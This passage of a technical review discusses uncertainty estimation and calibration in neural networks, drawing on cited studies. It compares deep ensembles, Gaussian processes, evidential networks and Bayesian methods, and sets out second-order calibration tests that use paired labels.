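Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat at severity 3, where they lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 pretrained encoders, but only by 2.4 points on average over all 15. At severity 5 they raised it for five of the seven photograph encoders. Because all five classifiers use the same features, they probably share many mistakes, which makes these results weaker evidence against ensembles than the same results from five whole networks would be.

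Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process had a larger effect. Under severe cloud, it roughly halved both ECE and the signed error (average confidence minus average accuracy), while accuracy stayed about the same. But on clean images, ECE rose from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from recognising the cloud. The rise in clean ECE probably means that the Gaussian process was underconfident on clean images, and a method that lowers every confidence will also reduce overconfidence under cloud. Suppose a ten-class classifier has a confidence of 0.84 on clean images, which matches its accuracy, and 0.65 under severe cloud, where its accuracy is 0.15, and that it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. A fixed temperature of 1.2 would lower its confidence on clean images to 0.73, about as far from its accuracy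 as the Gaussian process was. It would also lower its confidence under cloud to 0.54. That drop of 0.11 is almost half of the 0.25 needed to halve the gap between confidence and accuracy. Comparing the Gaussian process with a plain classifier softened in this way would show how much the Gaussian process adds.

Lehmann and colleagues first tried a Gaussian process based on the distance between inputs, but the fits were unstable, so they used a linear kernel. This amounts to a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, much like a Laplace approximation for the last layer. Unlike in SNGP, the variance doesn't automatically rise with distance from the training data. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty about the last layer can reduce overconfidence under a severe shift, but it provides little evidence about distance-based scores. Ovadia and colleagues had tried a different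 Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than their other last-layer methods.

Any method that acts on the last layer also depends on what information the encoder has kept. Lehmann and colleagues measured how well images kept their relative positions in feature space after corruption, on a scale where 1 means no change. The satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61, and the satellite encoders had higher ECE at every severity of every corruption. This resembles feature collapse, since an image that has lost most of its content should not keep nearly the same features. But the link between stable features and higher ECE is only a correlation, and the two groups differ in size and design. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, kept its features fairly stable and still made the fewest overconfident errors.

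The confidences were of little use for abstention either. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images but made almost no difference under severe cloud, because many wrong answers were among the confident ones.

### Why detection is easier than calibration

Detecting foreign inputs requires only that one group has higher scores than another. Calibration requires the score to lower the confidence by the right amount at every degree of shift in between. Suppose that three estimators temper the same classifier, with these average confidences:

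| | Clean | Light fog | Fog | Dense fog | Foreign class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Confidence with estimator A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Confidence with estimator B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Confidence with estimator C | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.15 |

If individual confidences stay close to these averages, all three estimators separate clean images from foreign classes perfectly. Average confidence also matches accuracy on clean images for all three, so labelled clean data give no reason to prefer one. In dense fog, however, confidence is still 45 points too high with B and 57 points too high with C. With C and a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would answer every foggy image. Labelled foggy images would be enough to correct the size of B's adjustments, but C's adjustments are also in the wrong order.

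Postels and colleagues point out that detection can succeed without any information about the classifier. A program could detect every image from a new camera by its file size, whether the camera doubles the classifier's error rate or leaves it unchanged. They give a related reason for the weak results of density scores. A density measures how common an input's features are under one fixed set of weights, but not how much the prediction would change under other weights that fit the data equally well.

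Lehmann and colleagues found that the 16 encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images barely predicted their ranking at cloud severity 3. The rank correlation was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With 16 encoders this figure is imprecise, but the correlation also fell as severity rose for the other two corruptions.

Distances and densities can still be useful for tempering. Tomani and colleagues lowered ECE on corrupted images by making the temperature depend on distances as well, and *Query2Uncertainty* reports a similar gain for 3D object detection. Under corruption, the ordinary calibration methods it tested were hardly better than no correction, while the versions that also used density did consistently better. The density-based versions also improved the calibration of class probabilities when the training and calibration scenes came from Boston and the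 test scenes from Singapore. In both papers, the distance or density score adjusts the classifier's existing probabilities, whereas DDU and MIR had to rank the errors by density alone.

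## Ensembles and evidential networks compared with a simulated reference

No dataset records how uncertain a model should be about an input, but artificial data allow a more direct check than testing whether an estimator detects images unlike the training data. A researcher who knows the process that generates the data can draw many training sets from it, train new networks on each, and measure how much their predictions vary. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) applies this check to eight methods and concludes that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete", because they leave out bias and usually cover only part of the variance.

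### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the task is to predict a number y, which equals f(x) plus random noise. The prediction depends on which training examples the network happened to get and on its random starting weights. Averaged over both, the squared error at x has three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + (f(x) − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions

The noise variance is the aleatoric part. The middle term is the squared bias, a systematic error that averaging more networks does not remove. Jiménez and colleagues count both the bias and the remaining variance term as epistemic because more data or a better model could reduce them.

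The variance has two sources of its own:

variance of the predictions = average variance between random starts on the same training set + variance between training sets, after averaging over starts

They call the first part procedural uncertainty and the second data uncertainty. The members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same training set, so their disagreement measures only procedural uncertainty. It can't show how the predictions would have changed with other training data or whether all the members share an error.

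Suppose f(x) is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, but the networks predict 0.4 on average, with a procedural variance of 0.03 and a data variance of 0.01. The epistemic part of the error is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.40, and an ensemble would estimate it at about 0.03.

The aleatoric estimate includes the missing bias. Networks for this kind of task often have a second output for the noise variance, which on average learns the real noise variance plus the squared error of the prediction. A network that predicts 0.4 here would learn a noise variance of 0.37 (0.36 from the squared error and 0.01 from the real noise), which is 37 times the real value. A user would conclude that the outcome is mostly random and that more data wouldn't help, when in fact the network has not learned the function.

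Regularisation makes this worse because it lowers the variance but raises the bias, so the ensemble's members agree more closely on a prediction that is further from the truth.

### Two hundred networks on a known function

For their main demonstration, Jiménez and colleagues used the function sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) with a noise variance of x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the function goes up and down more than seven times, with almost no noise. Beyond that, the function is smooth and easy to learn, but the noise is strong. A good estimator should give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

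They drew 20 training sets from this process and trained ten networks with different starting weights on each. The predictions of these 200 networks form the reference distribution, whose variance covers both data and procedural uncertainty. They compared this reference with the estimates of an ordinary ten-member ensemble and seven other methods. On the left, where there was hardly any noise, the ensemble failed to learn the function and gave a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one.

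The averages over all test points were as follows. The last two columns give the error in the estimated standard deviation of the noise.

| Method | Epistemic variance: 100 examples | 500 examples | Noise error: 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.239 | 0.131 |
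| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.308 | 0.152 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.751 | 0.967 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.800 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 7.870 | 1.936 |

(Variational inference replaces the exact Bayesian distribution over the weights with a simpler one, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from it.)

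With 100 examples, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Bias also put its predictions off by 0.147 on average, so the average squared bias was at least 0.147², or about 0.022. This is at least three times the ensemble's estimate.

The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave estimates far above the reference at both sample sizes, which contradicts the paper's statement that the estimates of all the methods fall below it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute high Bayesian estimates on small datasets to a failure to learn the function, and the large noise errors of these two methods with 100 examples fit that explanation. The explanation fits variational inference less well, because with 100 examples that method's noise error was as small as the ensemble's, but its estimate was nearly twice the reference.

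The lack of data uncertainty probably doesn't explain the ensemble's whole shortfall either. In the reference distribution, the procedural part was larger than the data part at almost every point, so with 100 examples it should have averaged more than 0.020, about three times the ensemble's estimate. The rest of the shortfall may come from a difference in training, since the researchers tuned each method separately, including its training time.

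### Taxi journeys

With real data, researchers can't draw new training sets at will, but they can split a very large dataset into separate ones. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi journeys into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each subset to predict the logarithm of a journey's duration. They then gave each method 1% of the data to learn from.

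Their averages imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. Some of the 0.0033 is probably procedural too, since an average of only five networks still depends on their starting weights. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, which is 86% of the procedural part but only 64% of the total. The estimate was too low on 80% of the test journeys according to the text, though a caption implies 70%.

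Among the other methods, dropout gave 0.0106, variational inference 0.0055 and the Laplace approximation 0.0137. The Gaussian process estimate was about five times too high, and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimate was about nine times too high.

The ensemble's 36% shortfall on the taxi data might do little harm. In the earlier example of MacKay's formula, the classifier still abstained correctly when the estimator understated the variance by up to about 40%. On the artificial function with 100 examples, the ensemble's shortfall was 83%, and an error that large would have led the classifier in that example to answer.

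Bootstrapping did not recover the missing data uncertainty. The bootstrapped ensemble, whose members each saw 60% of the examples, gave slightly lower estimates than the ordinary one on both the artificial function and the taxi data. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling can't supply observations the dataset lacks, and that the method is only approximate with limited data. That explains why the estimate was too low, but it is less clear why resampling didn't raise it at all.

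### From regression to classification

The networks in these experiments predict numbers, whereas a classifier has no separate output for the noise. The decomposition still holds for classification when the error is measured by negative log-likelihood. The noise is then the entropy of the true class probabilities. The bias is the divergence between those probabilities and a central prediction, which comes from averaging the networks' log-probabilities. The variance is the average divergence of the networks' predictions from that central prediction.

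Bias also ends up in the aleatoric estimate, as an example from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows. A classifier may give heads a probability of 0.5 because the coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails. Suppose each coin lands on its favoured side 99% of the time and every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5. The true noise is 0.08 bits and the bias is 0.92 bits. Because the members' predictions are identical, the mutual information is zero and the ensemble assigns the full 1 bit to aleatoric uncertainty.

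Johnson and colleagues also tested this with two-class data whose true probabilities changed slowly in some places and rapidly in others. With a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier both failed to learn the rapid changes but had low epistemic uncertainty there. An evidential network made the opposite error, with high uncertainty in a region it had learned well.

A more favourable account of ensembles comes from Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They prove that, as the training set grows, the mutual information from bootstrapped models approaches the value that exact Bayesian inference would give. With two classes and a true probability p, this value is approximately

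mutual information ≈ variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

so the same variance counts for about five times as much at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a procedural part and a data part and measured both on four classification tasks. On most tasks they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted versions of the training set (on ImageNet, four on each of four), and compared the result with an ordinary ensemble.

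| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ procedural part | Ensemble ÷ procedural part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ratios are slopes of fitted lines, so they give only a rough idea of the total. They suggest that the ensemble captured from about 54% of the total on skin lesions to 78% on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between the ensemble's estimates and the procedural part is high, so the two put inputs in nearly the same order.

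*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) also found that procedural variability was probably the largest component on real datasets. The two sides largely agree on what an ensemble measures. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the variance. They also suggest that training more members may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data.

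But their theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives exactly the true probabilities, which leaves no lasting bias. They acknowledge that this is doubtful for neural networks. When the assumption fails, more data can bring the members' predictions closer together while their shared error stays the same, as in Johnson and colleagues' experiment.

### The loss of an evidential network

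An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, with one positive parameter for each class, α₁ to α_K. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. If the averages stay the same, a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. With two classes, the parameters 6 and 4 give the first class an average probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, while 60 and 40 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05.

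The training data contain only ordinary labels, so the loss has to determine the sum of the parameters from those. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses the two kinds of loss in use. One kind computes the loss of the average class probabilities. The parameters 6 and 4 then have the same loss as 60 and 40, whatever the label, so the data don't determine the spread.

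The other kind computes the loss for every possible set of class probabilities and averages these losses over the Dirichlet distribution. This average does depend on the distribution's spread, but it is lowest when the spread is zero. If the first of two classes is correct 60% of the time, the expected negative log-likelihood is 0.726 for the parameters 6 and 4, 0.678 for 60 and 40, and approaches 0.673 as the parameters grow without limit in the same ratio. Zero spread is best because the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss of the average (Jensen's inequality).

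*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) illustrates this with a coin. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when the distribution over the probability of heads is concentrated entirely at 0.6, and the same is true after 600 heads in 1,000. Bayesian inference with a uniform prior would give a standard deviation of 0.14 in the first case and 0.015 in the second.

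The difficulty comes from the labels, each of which is a random draw from the true class probabilities. Many labels together provide evidence about those probabilities. But each input has only one true set of probabilities, so the data contain no draws from a distribution over such sets, as Bengs and colleagues point out. Suppose the probability of the first class is 0.6 for every input in one group, while for each input in another group it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0. If the model can't tell the inputs within a group apart, it should output a narrow distribution for the first group and a wide one for the second. But 60% of the labels belong to the first class in both groups, so any loss that scores one label at a time has the same expected value for both and can't favour a different spread for each.

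Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule because its expected value is lowest when a classifier gives the true class probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends this idea to second-order predictors. According to Jürgens and colleagues, the paper shows that the existing losses for these predictors are not proper.

### A spread set by the regulariser

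In practice, evidential networks don't become completely certain because developers add a regulariser. The usual one penalises the distance between the network's Dirichlet distribution and the uniform one, multiplied by a strength λ. For a coin that has come up heads 60% of the time, the average loss plus this penalty is lowest at the parameters

1 + 0.6/λ and 1 + 0.4/λ

This result doesn't depend on the number of tosses. With λ = 0.01, the parameters are 61 and 41 and the standard deviation is 0.048, whether there were 10 tosses or 1,000. With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.14.

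For a single coin, setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would solve the problem by reproducing Bayesian inference. But a network has many training examples close to some inputs and few close to others, so one λ can't be right for all of them. Jürgens and colleagues show that the regulariser in effect sets a fixed budget for the total uncertainty over the training examples, and that the budget's size depends on λ.

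Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, report that the epistemic uncertainty evidential networks learn does not vanish even with infinite data.

Jürgens and colleagues measured the errors against a reference distribution that covers only data uncertainty. They drew 100 training sets for a two-class problem and trained an ordinary network on each. The probability of the first class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They then trained evidential networks of the same design on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

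With the averaged loss and no regulariser, the distributions were almost as narrow as a single point. A regulariser of strength λ = 0.01 widened them, but they were still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data, and no other strength up to 0.5 clearly improved the match. With the loss of the average, the spread could differ greatly between training runs of the same network on the same data. A regulariser made the runs more alike but not more accurate.

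In the regression experiment, the evidential network's epistemic estimate with 500 examples exactly matched the reference value of 0.013, but this was almost certainly a coincidence. Between 100 and 500 examples, the estimate rose from 0.003 to 0.013 while the true variance fell by two thirds.

### Smaller estimates from larger models

Epistemic estimates can also change with the size of the network. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), Fellaji and Pennerath describe a "hole" where the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks becomes too small, making unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. They leave the explanation to future work.

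*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests how grouping networks can shrink an ensemble's uncertainty estimate. If 24 networks are divided into groups and the predictions within each group are averaged, the averages disagree less when the groups are larger, although the networks are the same. The mutual information of the full ensemble is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them, and larger groups shift more of it from between groups to within them. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kirsch found that the uncertainty estimates for images from outside that dataset fell steadily as the groups grew from 1 network to 12, and detection of those images got slightly worse.

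He hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal components, as an ensemble does, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. He trained ensembles of ten small networks of different widths on handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed.

Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network, and their disagreement came close to that of a real ensemble. This is consistent with the hypothesis but, as he says, doesn't prove it. When he used entropy as the score for both, the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting the clothing than the wide network.

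Another explanation comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. Under certain conditions, such networks all learn the same function from a given training set, whatever their starting weights. Procedural uncertainty is then zero, but data uncertainty remains because the function still depends on the training set, and any bias remains too. The members of an ensemble of very wide networks could therefore agree almost completely even if they were trained on very few examples. Real networks have a finite width, and it is hard to say how close the largest ones come to this limit.

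### What an estimate of the wrong size is good for

Whether an estimate is too large or too small depends on what it is supposed to measure. Jain and Bates try to estimate Bayesian mutual information, which depends on the model and on the assumptions made before seeing the data. Jürgens and colleagues compare the estimated spread with how much predictions vary between training sets. They acknowledge that this reference is not a ground truth, since it changes with the network's design and training. Jiménez and colleagues also include bias in the reference. Bengs and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty has no true value, because it describes the learner and not the data. For example, a more flexible model has more epistemic uncertainty about the same input.

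Other critics, whom Jiménez and colleagues cite, dispute the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that common definitions of the two contradict each other and that the estimates are often strongly correlated in practice. Jain and Bates accept that the two are often hard to separate but still use mutual information because it is widely used and works well in practice. Kirsch defends it on similar grounds. For tempering and abstention, the target that includes bias is probably the most relevant, since all the networks can agree on a wrong answer.

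Many uses only require ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty, though. Jürgens and colleagues think this is why evidential networks often do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Shen and Wornell suggest treating them as detectors of such inputs rather than as measures of uncertainty. In Kirsch's experiment with digits, detection of clothing images even improved slightly as the uncertainty estimates shrank. A score that only ranks inputs is enough for abstention if the threshold is chosen on held-out data. MacKay's formula needs the variance itself, and a rescaling constant like those JUCAL fits can correct only an error that is similar for every input.

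Bias can also distort the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. On the left side of the artificial function, the ensemble made its largest systematic errors, but its estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. With an abstention rule based on that estimate, the model would answer there at almost any threshold.

For high-stakes uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and combining several methods that capture different parts of the uncertainty. They also advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is sensible for deep ensembles, but estimates from other methods are not always lower bounds. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimate of 2.131 on the artificial function was about 50 times the reference variance, and the network that Johnson and colleagues tested gave high uncertainty estimates where it had little left to learn.

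Even a valid lower bound on uncertainty can justify abstaining but not answering. If the estimate is high enough to justify abstaining, the classifier should abstain, because the true uncertainty is at least as high. If the estimate is low, the true uncertainty could still be high, so a low estimate alone is no reason to answer.

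## How to test whether an epistemic estimate is calibrated

To check a confidence of 80%, one can collect many answers given at 80% and count how many are right. A variance is harder to check. Suppose an ensemble gives an X-ray a 50% probability of showing a bone that needs a cast, and its members' predictions have a variance of 0.16. The variance is meant to express how far the true probability may be from 50%, but the data give only a yes or a no for that X-ray, not the true probability.

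Researchers can get around this in simulations, but a test on real data has to group inputs for which the model gives the same or similar output and compare that output with the labels in the group. The main tests differ in what they compare, and some cannot detect when the variance is too large or too small.

### Two labels for the same input

The X-ray example comes from Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Suppose a model gives every scan in a large group a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, each with a true probability of 0.5, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't tell them apart. Half the labels are positive in both cases, so one label per scan can't distinguish them.

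A second label for each scan, for example from another doctor, can show whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. The two labels disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

The same comparison gives the variance in less extreme cases. If half the scans have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, both labels are positive for (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 41% of scans. If every scan had a probability of 0.5, the figure would be 25%. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the true probabilities, each of which is 0.4 away from the average. In general,

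share of inputs with two positive labels − (share of positive labels)² = variance of the true probabilities

This holds because the two labels are independent given the input, so both are positive with probability p². The variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average p.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, among the inputs it treats alike, its prediction equals the average of the true probabilities and its reported variance equals the variance of those probabilities.

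This definition includes the bias that disagreement between networks doesn't measure. In the earlier example of coins that land on their favoured side 99% of the time, all the ensemble's members predict 0.5, so its variance is zero. A second-order calibrated model would estimate a variance of 0.49², or about 0.24. Tossing each coin twice would reveal the ensemble's error, because both tosses would come up heads 49% of the time instead of the predicted 25%.

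A second-order calibrated model can still be useless. A model that gives every X-ray the overall average and the overall variance meets the definition, but it doesn't distinguish one X-ray from another.

The test also needs two independent labels, and these don't always exist. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a health outcome happens only once per patient. A hospital can ask two doctors instead, but then the "true probability" is the share of doctors who would say yes. If most doctors make the same mistake on a scan, their labels agree, and the mistake is scored as the truth.

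Two labels per input determine the variance but not the mutual information. Suppose 32% of inputs have a true probability of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, as in the group with 0.9 and 0.1, so the pairs of labels have the same frequencies in both groups. But the correct mutual information is 0.64 bits for this group and 0.53 bits for the other. A third label per input would not distinguish the groups either.

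Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k labels per input determine the first k moments of the true probabilities (the averages of p, p², ..., pᵏ). Recovering the whole distribution takes many more labels. With two classes and 100 labels per input, their bound still allows an average error of 0.05 in the recovered probabilities.

### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues use paired labels for training as well as testing. Their network predicts the first label and then predicts the second with the first as an additional input. If the network has already learned the true probability, the first label can't improve its second prediction. If it hasn't, the first label helps, and they call this "cheating". The reported variance for class y follows from how much the prediction changes:

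variance = p₁(y) · (p₂(y | y) − p₁(y))

Here p₁(y) is the probability that the first label is y, and p₂(y | y) is the probability that the second label is y when the first was. For the X-rays with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, p₁ is 0.5. After one positive label, the X-ray is probably one with a probability of 0.9, so the probability of another positive label rises to 0.82. The variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Once the network is trained, the user doesn't need a real first label, because they can feed in each possible label and compare the two probabilities.

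One can prove that a network's predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense exactly when its single predictions and variances are second-order calibrated. Known methods for improving ordinary calibration can therefore also improve epistemic estimates when applied to pairs.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10H, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with labels from more than 50 people per image. They treated the share of people who chose each class as the true probability, so they could compare the squared error of each prediction directly with the reported variance. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each image. The table shows most of the results, summed over classes. The calibration error is the average gap between reported variance and squared error across 100 bins.

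| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | Calibration error | Harder: reported | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
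| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

The ensemble's estimated variance was about a quarter of its actual squared error on the ordinary images and a tenth on the harder ones. Its squared error was almost three times as high on the harder images, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary ECE stayed at 0.03, so a user could not have told from either number that the predictions had become much worse. The SNGP network trained on pairs estimated the variance almost exactly right on both sets of images.

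The other methods were at a disadvantage because they received the two labels of each image as separate training examples. A fairer comparison would include an ensemble with its variance rescaled using paired labels. The scaling factor would need to be about 4 on the ordinary images and 11 on the harder ones, so a factor fitted on one set would be badly wrong on the other. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment gives no evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

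A calibrated variance also limits how far predictions can be from the true probabilities. For at least 95% of inputs with a given variance, the error is at most √(variance / 0.05). This bound is conservative: at a variance of 0.16 it allows an error of 1.79, which is no constraint, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The variance must be 0.0005 or lower to keep the bound within 0.1.

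For two-class models that are not calibrated, Johnson and colleagues correct the variance with held-out pairs. With labels y₁ and y₂ (each 0 or 1) and prediction p̂, they compute

(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) / reported variance

for each input. The numerator is on average the squared error (p − p̂)², although p itself never appears in it. If the reported variances were a quarter of the right size everywhere, the ratio would average 4. They multiply all the variances by an upper confidence limit for this average, after raising very small variances to a minimum value. The resulting intervals are valid for any data distribution, but only on average over all inputs. As with ordinary ECE, variances that are too small on unfamiliar inputs can be offset by variances that are too large on familiar ones. Their illustration used a million pairs.

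They also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. Suppose the model gives "That is 7" a probability p₁ of 0.1 as the first answer. Let p₂ be the probability it gives the same response as the second answer, after seeing it as the first. If p₂ is 0.5, the model is unsure whether the digit is 7. If p₂ is also 0.1, p₁ is low only because a true answer can be phrased in many ways. The ratio p₁ / p₂ is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. For a calibrated model, the chance that a response is false is at most 1 minus this ratio.

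In the experiment, false responses were usually slightly less frequent than this limit allows. But the ratio was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for a few responses it exceeded 10,000. These were mostly malformed responses unlike anything in the training data. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest withholding responses whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction. This is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover the responses that prompted the suggestion.

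### How much data the test needs

Because different inputs rarely get exactly the same output from a network, the test usually groups inputs into bins, as ECE does. If a bin's average label is known to be 0.5, a rough estimate of the variance takes few pairs. The product (y₁ − 0.5)(y₂ − 0.5) is 0.25 when the two labels agree and −0.25 when they don't. Its average over 100 pairs estimates the variance with a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to tell a variance of 0.16 from zero.

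Stricter guarantees require more data. To estimate the distribution of pairs to within 0.1 with 95% certainty, the bound in Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 1,000 pairs per bin for two classes and about 8,200 for ten. These are worst-case figures for a single bin, and a test with 100 bins would multiply them by 100.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, remove the bins but still need two labels per input. They add a little random noise to the predicted mean and variance. This makes the expected label a very smooth function of the noisy outputs, so a polynomial can approximate it well. They then fit one polynomial to the first label, which estimates the average true probability, and another to the product of the two labels, which estimates the average of its square.

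The error in the estimated miscalibration shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, apart from a logarithmic factor. Provably, no method can do better than 1/√n in this setting. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pairs, whereas a method with bins that become finer as the data grow needs about sixteen times as many.

Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of bins also gives a rate of 1/√n, so the advantage of adding noise is mainly that nobody has to choose the bins. The guarantee applies only to the noisy model, so the user has to keep adding the noise in practice, and the same input may then get slightly different outputs each time. Some such compromise is unavoidable, since they also show that without the noise or another restriction, the worst-case error need not shrink at all.

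### Recalibrating the variance

The two polynomials can also correct the model. The first gives a new mean, and the second minus the square of the first gives a new variance. Ciosek and colleagues call this second-order Platt scaling, after a standard method for recalibrating confidence. Unlike JUCAL's single stretching factor, this correction depends on both the mean and the variance, so it can also change the ranking of inputs by variance.

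In one simulation, correcting an ensemble of 20 poorly trained networks with 20,000 labelled pairs raised the correlation between the reported and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. However, all 20 networks had been trained on the same 24 examples. Anyone with 20,000 labelled pairs would do better to train on most of them, and recalibrating the resulting ensemble would probably improve it less.

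Another simulation shows when the size of the variance matters. A clinic can refer patients with predicted probabilities near 0.5 to specialists at a cost of 0.06. For some of these patients the true probability really is about 0.5, and a referral achieves nothing. The others belong to a hidden subtype with a true probability of 0.12 or 0.88, and a referral is worth far more than it costs. At a mean of 0.5, the expected net gain is

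2 × variance − 0.06

The true variance for the hidden subtype is about 0.145, which gives a gain of 0.23, but the uncorrected model's variance is 0.06, which gives an estimated gain of only 0.06. If the clinic refers everyone with a positive estimated gain, the uncorrected variance works as well as the corrected one. If the clinic requires a gain of at least 0.1, using the uncorrected variance means it refers almost none of the patients with the hidden subtype. The uncorrected model ranks the patients correctly, so a threshold chosen from the results of past referrals would also work. The size of the variance needs to be accurate when the clinic sets the threshold from known costs.

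Their last experiment used real labels, from 300 weather-related items that 20 people had each classified. The task was to find items on which two new people would disagree. In the top 5% of the ranking, the disagreement rate was 46.4% with second-order Platt scaling, 30.9% with a version that corrected only the mean, and 49.8% with a perfect ranking. But the researchers constructed the uncertainty scores themselves, in a pattern that no method using a single score could exploit. The experiment therefore shows that the correction can use such a pattern, but does not establish whether real estimators produce one.

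### Epistemic calibration with one label

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion for two-class models that output a distribution over probabilities, such as the predictions of an ensemble's members. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among inputs for which it outputs the same distribution, the share of positive labels equals the distribution's mean. The criterion needs only one label per input.

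He shows that an equivalent condition is that the members' average squared distance from the share of positive labels equals their variance. This looks like a test of the variance, but it isn't one. Write r for the share of positive labels in a group, φ for a member's prediction, and μ and v for the mean and variance of these predictions. Then

average of (r − φ)² = average of ((r − μ) + (μ − φ))² = (r − μ)² + v

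The cross term disappears because μ − φ averages to zero. When the result is set equal to v, the variance cancels from both sides, leaving (r − μ)² = 0. The condition therefore tests only the mean, and any variance satisfies it.

The next table applies the criterion to groups in which the mean prediction and the share of positive labels are both 0.5:

| True probabilities | Reported variance | Average of (r − φ)² | Epistemically calibrated | Second-order calibrated |
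|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| all 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | yes | no |
| half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
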